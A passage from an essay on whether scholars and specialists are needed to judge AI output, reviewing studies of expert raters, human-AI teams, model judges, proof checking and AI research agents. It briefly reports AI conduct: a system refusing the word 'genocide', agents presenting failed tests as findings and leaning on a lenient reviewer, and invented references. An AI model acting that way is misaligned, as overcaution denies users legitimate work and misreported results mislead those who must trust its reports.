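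Scholars could also help decide what a model should refuse to discuss. In *The humanities must have a role in overseeing AI ‘censorship’*, Waddington and de Blacquiere-Clarkson, both at the University of Leeds and one of them a historian, describe researchers who asked an AI system for a conference poster titled "GenAI and Genocide Studies". The system flagged the word "genocide" and suggested "G Studies" instead. They also describe Google's Gemini Advanced stopping partway through digitising a Nazi document. They want humanities experts on red teams, which look for faults in a model at the developer's request, and report that OpenAI's list of desired expertise for its red team left out the humanities. A historian would be more useful for predicting which legitimate requests a filter is likely to block, before it goes into use, than for spotting absurd results like "G Studies", which any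 user could recognise.

### Teaching people to judge

The student who asked about Nero could have done most of the checking herself if she had known what to ask. Universities already teach such questions, and students who learn them can together check far more answers than a scholar could. Martin Zeilinger of Abertay University, a contributor to *Doing AI Differently*, writes that all AI users now need skills in rhetoric, the study of how language persuades. A reader with some training in rhetoric might notice how much the sentence about the three historians relies on the word "confirm" to persuade.

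Teaching could also take place inside the software. In *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations*, von Davier and Forlizzi (2026) describe two tools that question their users, including ArtBot, which is for interpreting works of art. They conclude from their observations and users' comments that subject-specific questions can support critical thinking, especially if the tool depends on the user's own contribution. Users' comments are weak evidence, because people can enjoy answering questions about a painting without getting better at spotting a bad interpretation of it.

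Teaching has limits even when students learn what they are taught. In Qazi and Ali's 2025 trial, flawed recommendations still misled doctors trained in AI. A course in source criticism may do better or worse, but students who use the method in an exam won't necessarily use it when they are busy.

### An interest in the answer

Many people who make these arguments would benefit if others accepted them. Klein and her co-authors end by asking for research money, co-authorship and leadership positions for humanities scholars. The Turing Institute's white paper warns that funding for the humanities is shrinking just as AI developers are coming to need them. Piotrowska (2026), in *Humanities cuts leave us defenceless in the age of AI*, begins with a doctoral student whose philosophy department is closing. One reader commented below the article that the humanities should defend themselves on their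 own merits, or they would become an add-on to whatever science is in fashion.

Humanities scholars have an interest in concluding that their work is needed, but that doesn't make the conclusion false. AI companies have an interest too, since they save money if their own automatic tests are good enough. Hemment and Kommers led the white paper and also co-wrote *Computational Hermeneutics*. Maria Antoniak and Meredith Martin helped write both of these and *Provocations*. Because the three texts share authors, their agreement shouldn't count as three separate endorsements.

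The white paper also claims that the Chinese company DeepSeek achieved competitive performance by integrating humanities scholars into its technical teams, and that this demonstrates the measurable value of the approach. But the fact that DeepSeek employed such scholars doesn't show that its models would have been worse without them.

Most of Wallach's co-authors work at Microsoft Research and have no stake in preserving a humanities department. They also make the most modest claim, that consulting social scientists is probably a good idea when the stakes are high. Supporting a stronger claim would require giving the same AI answers to scholars and to careful readers from outside these fields, then counting the problems each group finds.

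## Tests of scholars and other specialists as judges of AI text

Very few experiments have compared scholars with outside readers in this way. More often, researchers ask only experts to judge AI text. Such studies show how many faults experts report, but a lay reader given an hour might have reported most of them too. A fair test also needs a standard other than the experts' own opinion, such as an original text or a survey of real people.

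Where no such standard exists, researchers often measure how far the experts agree with one another using kappa, a score that is 1 when judges always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. Suppose two readers each choose the better of two passages. If they choose by tossing coins, they will agree half the time, which gives a kappa of 0. If they agree three-quarters of the time, kappa is 0.5. High agreement rules out random judgement, but people with the same training can make the same mistake.

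### Poems and fiction

In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Brian Porter and Edouard Machery asked people with no special knowledge of poetry to tell poems by ten well-known poets from imitations by GPT-3.5. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly below chance. In a second experiment, lay readers rated the imitations higher than the real poems on qualities such as rhythm and beauty. Porter and Machery suggest that the imitations were easier to understand, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the real poems for a machine's incoherence. Poetry scholars might have rated the same poems quite differently, but establishing this would require testing them as well.

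Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared the judgements of 28 readers trained in creative writing with those of 516 college-educated members of the public. Readers saw pairs of passages, one written by a graduate of a leading American creative-writing programme and the other by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each passage was up to 450 words long and imitated the style of one of 50 award-winning authors, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang. Without knowing which passage was AI-generated, readers chose the one that was closer to the author's style and the one that was better written.

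In the first round, the researchers gave the models instructions and a few examples. In the second, they fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 authors.

| How the AI passages were produced | What readers judged | Trained readers chose AI | General readers chose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and examples | Style | about 29% | about 51% |
| Instructions and examples | Quality | about 27% | about 57% |
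| Fine-tuning | Style | 74% | 80% |
| Fine-tuning | Quality | 58% | 70% |

The first two rows follow from the paper's odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The paper describes the trained readers' preference for human writing in the first round as six- to eight-fold. But its ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, which squares the preference when there are only two passages to choose from. The second round confirms this. Readers who choose the AI passage 74% of the time choose it about 2.8 times as often as the human one, and the square of 2.8 is close to the published ratio of 8.16. In the first round, trained readers therefore chose the human passage between two and three times as often as the AI one, still a clear preference, which the general readers did not share.

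The trained readers also agreed with one another much more than the general readers did. In the first round, their kappa was 0.58 for style and 0.41 for quality, compared with 0.10 and 0.08 for the general readers. The general readers' slight preference for AI prose was therefore hardly a shared judgement, while the trained readers seemed to apply a common standard. That could be a standard of good writing or just the taste of the similar programmes in which they had all learned to write.

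Trained readers seem to have disliked the AI passages partly because of their clichés. The more confident a detection program was that an AI had written a passage, the less often these readers chose it, and cliché density accounted for about 16% of that link. After the AI was fine-tuned, the program flagged only 3% of its passages, down from 97%, and the trained readers came to prefer them.

The trained readers may have objected to real weaknesses, or they may have recognised a machine by its habits and marked it down for that. In either case, much of what they noticed was specific to how those models wrote when prompted, and fine-tuning removed it at a median cost of 81 dollars per author. A critic who learned to spot AI prose in 2024 can't assume that the same signs will work on a newer model.

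### Translation

Judges of translation have a firmer standard than taste, because they can compare the result with the original. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Markus Freitag and colleagues (2021) had professional translators read whole documents and mark the errors in the output of leading systems from a 2020 competition. The professionals' ranking of the systems differed substantially from the one based on crowdworkers' earlier ratings, and the professionals clearly preferred human translations to machine ones.

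The study also compared both groups with automatic metrics, programs that score translations. Some of the newer metrics came closer to the professionals' judgements than the crowdworkers did. On this evidence, a developer who can't afford translators might do better with a good program than with untrained people. But identifying a good program requires professionals' ratings. The translation systems in the study predate today's chatbots, so the results are weak evidence of how many errors translators would find now.

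The professionals used a fixed list of error types and their knowledge of two languages. With the same list, a crowdworker could have labelled an awkward sentence more consistently, but she could not have noticed a mistranslation that reads well unless she understood the original.

### Journalists and AI answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, organised one of the largest tests of experts as judges. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a report by the EBU and the BBC, 271 journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers to 30 common questions, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" The free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity generated the answers in May and June 2025.

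The journalists rated each answer for accuracy, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, editorialising (adding a point of view that the source did not express) and context. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and context (14%). Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, mostly because of sourcing, while the other three assistants averaged about 34%.

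Differences between questions give some idea of where the journalists' knowledge mattered. Leaving sourcing aside, they found significant problems in 9% of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and in 40% of the answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" A good answer to the Orbán question must explain what critics and supporters claim and who holds which view. But the share was even higher, at 47%, for the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, a question that depends on finding an up-to-date figure.

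Different errors in the same AI answer can take different skills to catch. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini treated a Radio France comedy segment as serious reporting and linked to a video from *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information. Anyone could have discovered that the link was wrong by opening it, but someone who knows French radio would recognize the satire much more easily.

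Each broadcaster's journalists graded only that broadcaster's set of answers, so comparing broadcasters can't show whether two journalists would have graded the same answer alike. The project provided definitions, examples and briefings to make the grading consistent. Project teams then checked whether clear evidence supported every significant problem the journalists reported. This check should remove false alarms, but it does much less to find problems that a journalist overlooked.

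The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, because AI assistants compete with them for audiences. The organisers hid the assistants' names from the graders, which prevented favouritism among the four companies but not a general suspicion of AI. More importantly for premise 4, no lay readers graded the same answers, so the study doesn't show how many of the mistakes only a journalist would have caught. It is still good evidence that the assistants made many mistakes.

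The assistants had already improved on the BBC's own questions, where the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%. Newer results are mixed. In January 2026, Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa, a Polish press research company, presented a smaller replication with 60 questions each for ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, reports significant problems in 46% of the answers, almost exactly the international figure.

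That match is partly a coincidence. Gemini did better in Poland than in the EBU study (57% compared with 76%), while ChatGPT did worse (55% compared with 36%), and the two differences nearly cancel out. In Poland, significant problems appeared in 33% of answers on topics from national daily newspapers, compared with 60% of answers on topics from specialist magazines on subjects such as health, building and gardening. If that difference is real, general reporters may be the wrong judges of answers on specialist subjects, which most need checking.

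In 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks, starting in mid-July. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, the chatbots were usually right and resisted well-established falsehoods. But some chatbots answered a question correctly on one day and wrongly on another, an inconsistency that a single day of testing would have missed.

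One of Full Fact's findings also shows how practice can help people explain an AI's error. On 4 August, Gemini said that 12,210 migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of the year. The fact-checkers worked out that Gemini had taken the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July, but had not subtracted those on 1 August itself. A reader could have found the error by looking up the official figure, but working out its cause takes more experience with such statistics and is more useful to a developer who wants to prevent similar errors.

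### Historians as authors of the answer key

Most tests of AI and history involve historians, but their work usually comes before the AI writes anything. For *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a test from the Seshat Global History Databank, a database on some 600 past societies. History experts and graduate assistants had assembled and reviewed its entries. Each question asked a model whether a certain feature was present, inferred present, inferred absent or absent in a society during a certain period.

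The distinction between "absent" and "inferred absent" matters to historians. Suppose archaeologists have found no coins at a site. If contemporary documents describe a society that traded entirely by barter, historians may conclude that coins were absent. If the lack of finds is their only evidence, they may infer that coins were absent, but a single find could prove them wrong. If a model writes "this society had no coins" in both cases, most readers would not know which kind of evidence the claim rests on.

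The best of the seven models, GPT-4 Turbo, reached a balanced accuracy of 46%, and the worst, Llama-3.1-8B, 33.6%. Guessing would give 25%. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's success rates on the four kinds of answer, so a model can't score well by always choosing the most common one. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* gives GPT-4 Turbo a plain accuracy of 53%, which suggests that it did better on the more common answers.

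All seven models are now old, and evidence on current ones is thin. *Reasoning4Sciences*, a survey from June 2026, notes that nobody had systematically compared models that write out intermediate reasoning with other models on historical tasks. *On Path to Multimodal Historical Reasoning* introduced harder questions, in 29 languages, that included manuscripts and images. GPT-4o got 18.6% of them right. With tools for searching archives, translating and reading old documents, a system based on the same model got 28.5% right at the first attempt, which is a large improvement but still a low score.

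Newer tests are meant to assess historical reasoning instead of knowledge of isolated facts. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, worked with specialists to write 400 questions about the Chinese imperial examinations, which lasted more than 1,300 years. They also wrote 10,891 marking criteria, about 27 per question. *Lost in Historical Time?* (2026) uses open-ended tasks from the Polish school-leaving examination in history and compares models' results with those of human candidates.

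Detailed criteria are a way to reuse expert judgement. A historian who decides once that a good answer must mention a certain dispute doesn't have to read every answer to check. But the criteria can only cover what she thought of in advance. If a model makes an unexpected mistake, such as treating a later forgery as a contemporary document, its answer might still satisfy all 27 criteria.

These benchmarks therefore measure models much better than they measure historians. *Évaluation des capacités de réponse de larges modèles de langage* (2024) comes a little closer to testing free judgement. It assessed ten models' answers to several types of question that historians ask, and found the answers too inaccurate overall, inconsistent, and uneven in their handling of French. But a test of historians as judges would need several historians to grade the same answers independently, alongside readers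 from outside the field.

### Summaries that claim too much

Some faults are hard to notice because the wording changes only slightly. For example, a medical paper might report that a drug lowered blood pressure in a trial where most patients were over 65, and a model might summarise this as "the drug lowers blood pressure". That summary would apply the result to everyone, including young people the researchers never tested.

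Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts to see whether the summaries made broader claims. Peters is a philosopher, and Chin-Yee works in both medicine and the history and philosophy of science. One sign they looked for was a change from the past tense to the present. Most of the models produced broader claims than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy.

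Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries with human-written ones. They describe the AI summaries as nearly five times more likely to contain broad generalisations, but this is based on an odds ratio of 4.85. If 10% of the human summaries had overgeneralised, that ratio would mean about 35% of the AI ones did, or 3.5 times as many. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, although the newest ones tested date from early 2025. PsyPost's *AI chatbots often misrepresent scientific studies and newer models may be worse* points out that the study used few prompts and mostly medical texts, and that experts had written the human summaries.

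Philosophers have long been interested in the difference between "these patients improved" and "patients improve", which may be why one of them thought to look for it. But once a researcher has described the signs, a reader with both texts could check for many of them without a degree in philosophy or medicine. Deciding whether a particular generalisation was justified would take more medical knowledge, since some trial results do apply to people outside the trial.

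### Models in place of survey respondents

Social scientists have also tested the answers a model gives when it plays the part of a survey respondent. These answers cost far less than a real survey. In *Out of One, Many* (2023), Lisa Argyle and colleagues reported that GPT-3 could reproduce many patterns in American survey data.

In the more sceptical *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, James Bisbee and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT take on the characteristics of many different Americans and say how warmly each felt towards 11 social and political groups. On average, its answers were close to those of real people in the American National Election Study.

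ChatGPT's answers varied less than people's did, and the links between characteristics and opinions often differed from those in the real survey. A client who saw only the averages might still have been satisfied. If half of a hypothetical population rated a group at 20 out of 100 and the other half at 80, a model that answered 50 for everyone would get the average exactly right but miss the division. The same prompt also produced significantly different results three months later, which would make a study based on it hard to repeat.

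The version of ChatGPT used in that experiment is obsolete, and current models may do better or worse. The checks are still useful, and they are standard practice in survey research. The researchers could find these faults without knowing more about American politics than other people, because they had a real survey to compare with and knew that an average can hide a division.

### Historians and fact-checkers

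The most serious evidence against relying on scholars comes from an experiment on judging websites, carried out before chatbots were in wide use. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) studied how experts judge online information. Historians seemed an obvious choice because they evaluate sources for a living. The study compared ten historians with doctorates, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 first-year Stanford University students, who thought aloud as they judged live websites.

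In one task, participants compared articles on bullying from two American medical organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the main professional body, with 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians is a group of perhaps 200 to 500 members that broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. Participants had up to five minutes for each site and could search anywhere on the web.

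Another task concerned minimumwage.com, which argued that higher wages would raise prices and eliminate jobs. A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels had created both the site and its parent, the Employment Policies Institute, which the site described as a nonprofit research organisation.

| Measure | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on the College's site (out of 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
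| Average score on the Academy's site (out of 2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Average score on minimumwage.com, before a hint (out of 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Discovered the public relations firm | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 25 |
| Average time taken by those who did | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |

Every fact-checker considered the Academy more reliable, while five of the historians would not choose between the two, and 60% of the students chose the College. Two coders marked a sample of the participants' conclusions and agreed on 92% of them (kappa = 0.90), so the differences between groups are unlikely to come from inconsistent marking.

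The fact-checkers succeeded by lateral reading, which means leaving a site to see what other sources say about it. One spent eight seconds on the College's page before searching for the organisation's name, and within two minutes he understood both its position and the wording of the article. The fact-checkers left that page after an average of 32 seconds, compared with 88 seconds for the eight historians who left it. After ten minutes, most of the historians had still learned almost nothing about either organisation.

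Historians mostly stayed on the site and read it closely. Seven of the ten commented on the College's references, and several took them as a reason to trust the article. Only six of the ten references were to refereed journals, and the others included an online dictionary and two Yahoo News blogs. MiddleWeb's *Teach Students to Read Like Fact Checkers Do* relays Wineburg's explanation that scholars are used to publications in which other safeguards keep citations reliable, but unfamiliar websites have no such safeguards.

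The scoring favoured people who investigated the organisation behind a site, as fact-checkers do at work. But this is a weak excuse for the historians, because source criticism also begins by asking who made a document. They had the right question but often looked for the answer in the document itself. Some tried to search elsewhere but lacked the skill. One typed "minimum wage.com" with a space and without quotation marks, and got a page of results from the organisation she was investigating.

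The experiment was small, and the fact-checkers were younger than the historians (average age 34 versus 47). People who are good at searching may also be more likely to become fact-checkers. Still, being a historian did not prevent lateral reading, since two historians did it almost from the start.

Unlike a website, an AI answer often has no owner with a hidden agenda, so knowing who published it does little to help the reader judge whether a particular sentence is true. The reader has to check the claim itself against another source. The historians' trust in references may be even more dangerous with chatbots, which can invent references, as they have in research papers.

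Leaving the page also works only if the reader finds a better source. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a test in which the American broadcaster NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard put questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods to chatbots and search engines. The test used 30 questions, six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the falsehoods, and they also did better than the AI summaries above the search results. A reader who leaves a chatbot's answer and trusts the first thing on a results page may therefore end up worse informed. In 2017, one of the fact-checkers skipped the first four results before choosing one, a habit that matters more now.

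### Knowledge, method or practice

The translation study gives the strongest evidence that subject knowledge matters, since comparing the two texts requires understanding both languages. Outside AI, Wineburg and McGrew mention a 2011 study in which people who knew more about cars were better at finding errors in Wikipedia. The history benchmarks also rely on subject knowledge, but for writing the questions and answers rather than judging finished text.

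Method explains more of the findings by Peters and Chin-Yee and by Bisbee's team. A careful reader could learn to compare the scope of two claims, or the spread of two sets of answers, much faster than she could learn a language. The EBU study credits journalists with all three skills. The most common fault it found was bad sourcing, which a reader can often detect by opening a link, although the comedy segment shows that a reader sometimes also needs to know the source.

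Practice best explains the results for fiction and websites. Chakrabarty's trained readers had spent years writing and criticising prose. Most of the fact-checkers had only bachelor's degrees, but they judged unfamiliar websites every working day. Their success weakens the idea that a doctorate in history makes someone a good judge of any AI answer about society. It does not show that a fact-checker would judge an answer about Nero better than a historian of Rome, because the websites were unrelated to the historians' research. An editor who needs that answer checked should look for someone who knows the evidence about Nero and habitually opens the sources.

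## Objections to the human check

Even when an editor finds the right specialist, the check may not be worth doing. The specialist might change right answers to wrong ones, a program might find the same errors faster, or there might be far more text than anyone can read. These possibilities count against premise 5, that no automatic check can replace human work, and against the conclusion that human work is necessary.

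### When people make the result worse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 to see whether people and AI do better together than apart. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well an AI did alone, and how well people did working with the AI.

The differences are given as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary. If the standard deviation on a test is 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a gap of 5 points. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). The table breaks down the second comparison.

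| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing from fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 (could be due to chance) |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |

In one of these studies, an AI recognised fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people with 55%. People who saw the AI's verdicts reached 69%, which was still worse than the AI alone. In the same study's bird identification task, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, human checks help most where the AI is weak, and may help less as models keep improving. The trial in which GPT-4 alone outscored doctors who used it fits the same pattern.

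Most of the systems in those experiments predate chatbots. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing AI, points out that the loss disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023, which gave some reason to hope that the problem was fading. But the loss reappeared in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update restricted to generative AI that combined 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the results could be used for the second comparison, because few experiments measure the AI alone. Results also varied widely between experiments.

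Over-reliance can't explain why people with an AI's advice do worse than the AI. Someone who accepted every answer would do exactly as well as the AI, so people who do worse must be rejecting right answers more often than they correct wrong ones. This is under-reliance, and one cause is algorithm aversion. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people choose whether to bet on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. People who had seen the model's forecasts and how they turned out were less likely to choose it, even when it had beaten the person. In a later study by the same researchers, people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

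Not everyone is averse to algorithms. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that lay people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Professional forecasters relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. People who check AI output all day may be especially prone to aversion because they see more of its errors than ordinary users do, but these experiments did not test that.

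The meta-analyses are evidence against requiring a person to approve every output. Where an AI is clearly better than the people checking it, letting them overrule its answers will probably lower accuracy. But finding out whether an AI is better requires testing it and the people on the same cases, with an answer key. That test is itself a human assessment, of the system rather than of each answer. The experiments also leave out tasks that have no answer key, such as explaining the uprising of 1857.

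Dividing the work between people and AI may be better than having a person review all of it. In the 2026 update, people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this is only a correlation, because experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways.

### Programs that check other programs

In the Louisiana case, a simple program could have fetched each cited decision and searched it for the quoted words, a check the lawyer did not make. That check would have exposed the invented quotations in seconds, though not the real ones that the motion misrepresented.

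Other programs check claims in ordinary prose. In *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind described one that splits an answer into single claims, runs web searches on each, and uses a model to classify whether the results support it. On about 16,000 claims, its verdicts matched those of crowdworkers 72% of the time. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements and judged the program right in 76. The program also cost about a twentieth as much as the crowdworkers.

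This is strong evidence against premise 5 for claims that anyone can look up. If such a program were given the invented answer about the Montgomery bus boycott, it would almost certainly correct the date of Rosa Parks's arrest, and it should report that it found no support for the mayor's remark. Like any sentence-by-sentence check, it would miss the omitted lawsuit.

Developers often use another model to judge whole answers. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues (2023) reported in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* that GPT-4 agreed with people about which of two chatbot answers was better 85% of the time, excluding ties, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time. Agreement was lower on specialist subjects. Annalisa Szymanski and colleagues (2024) found that specialists and a model judge agreed on 68% of comparisons in dietetics and 64% in mental health. Specialists also disagree among themselves,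 so 100% agreement would be the wrong target. Newer model judges may do better.

A more lasting problem is that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would match only a third of the time.

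Suppose a model answers 1,000 such questions and gets 100 wrong. A second model with the same error rate answers them too, and a person reviews only the questions on which the two disagree. If their errors are unrelated, both models will be wrong on about ten questions and give the same wrong answer on about three, so the person will see about 97 of the first model's 100 errors. If their errors are correlated, so that both are wrong on 50 questions and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the person will miss 30 errors instead of about three.

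*AutoAnalysis*, the review with the latest evidence that people make AI's results worse, itself depends on human checking and still needs more of it. AI agents screened 15,495 records, chose the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers audited 30 papers at each stage, but even if all 30 in an audit had been right, almost 10% of the rest could have been wrong. A second agent from a different model family checked a larger sample and mostly agreed with the first, though Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that models from different families may still make similar errors.

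### What a proof checker certifies

Mathematics has a check that does not share a model's errors. Lean is a programming language in which a person or a model can write a theorem and its proof. A small program called the kernel then tests whether each step follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms, the definitions and earlier theorems. The kernel does not estimate how plausible a proof looks, so an invalid proof is no more likely to pass because it is persuasive.

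OpenAI put this to use on a large scale on 6 October 2026, when it released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, covering 372 families of related results. The manuscripts came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof by late November.

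OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error, such as a plus in place of a minus, invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 others to repair proofs, statements and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Lean rejects invalid steps, so a complete formal proof should have revealed the sign error before release. A referee who reads line by line is slower than Lean and more likely to miss an error, so premise 5 is false for checking the steps of a proof.

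However, Lean can't determine whether the formal statement matches the paper's claim. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If a model writes "odd numbers" instead of "primes" in the Lean file, the proof becomes trivial, since any even number is 1 plus an odd number, and Lean will accept it. Anyone who reads the file can spot that substitution. But a research result may rest on dozens of definitions, any of which could be slightly wrong in a way that only a specialist is likely to notice.

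A different kind of mismatch occurred with OpenAI's best-known result, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, which it released in September with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still believes the Lean code solves the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the Lean proof is not evidence that the paper's proof is correct, although readers would naturally treat it as such.

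Lean also does not check whether a result is new or matters to anyone. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, read 30 of the manuscripts in his field and found only seven relevant. In an earlier dispute over an OpenAI result on soficity, a property of some infinite groups in algebra, the mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio complained that the press release made human research look stalled when two recent papers had advanced it. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that he thought OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to give proper credit in the paper.

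A model could also do some of this work. It could compare a Lean file with the paper, or search the literature for earlier results much faster than a person could. But a fallible model would then be doing the checking again, which brings back the problem of shared errors. Judging whether a theorem matters is harder to hand over, because it depends partly on what mathematicians want to understand. A model might predict their judgments well, but someone would still need to test its predictions against what mathematicians actually think.

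### Research without a proof checker

Most research has no automatic checker like Lean. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude agents had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, and one of them detected a repeating pattern beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Outside experts quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* called the finding interesting but preliminary. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and finding out will take laboratory work.

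Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his group had been studying the system for four years. He had used Claude in that research and worried that Anthropic had trained later models on what he shared. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and knew of no earlier publication describing the system. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic accepts that earlier research had identified the enzyme but claims to have discovered the pattern next to it. No evidence has emerged that Mestre's work reached the model.

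If Mestre is right, his results make the pattern more likely to be real but weaken the claim that Claude found it first. His group had not published, so neither a person nor a program could have found the overlap by searching the literature. Only someone who knew the unpublished work and saw the announcement could have noticed it.

In a more controlled test, people with this kind of knowledge graded papers written by AI. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. The agents had six days, 3,000 dollars of model use and extra computing power to write their own papers. An author of each original paper then graded the result as a conference reviewer would, on a scale from 1 to 6. The grades were 2 and 1, both clear rejections.

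The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. But they dropped promising ideas after tests on small or artificial datasets and presented the failures as findings. One reviewer objected that an agent had tried a few signals and concluded that no useful ones existed.

More importantly for premise 5, AI reviewers had already pointed out many of the same faults. In one paper, the human reviewer and the AI reviewer both called the personality traits "hand-picked". But the AI reviews listed the worst faults among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the study. One reviewing tool had recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its recommendation too much weight.

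Automatic review found many of the right faults but did not make clear which were fatal. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether it recognised bad research or would have rejected anything. A fair test would include some good papers. The human verdicts have weaknesses too, because the graders knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The study covered only two papers, and stronger models have come out since.

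### More output than people can read

Even if specialists are the best judges, they can't read everything that models now write. OpenAI's summary of its mathematical results was itself about 40 pages long. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, experts usually take months or years to accept a major result. Bad proofs also take up their time. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, models solved about eight problems in the first round of First Proof, a test on research problems, but also wrote thousands of pages of worthless proofs, some with a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation.

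*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports on 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its programmers' output with AI. It covers January 2024 to April 2026 and counts pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-written.

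| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of reviewers (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

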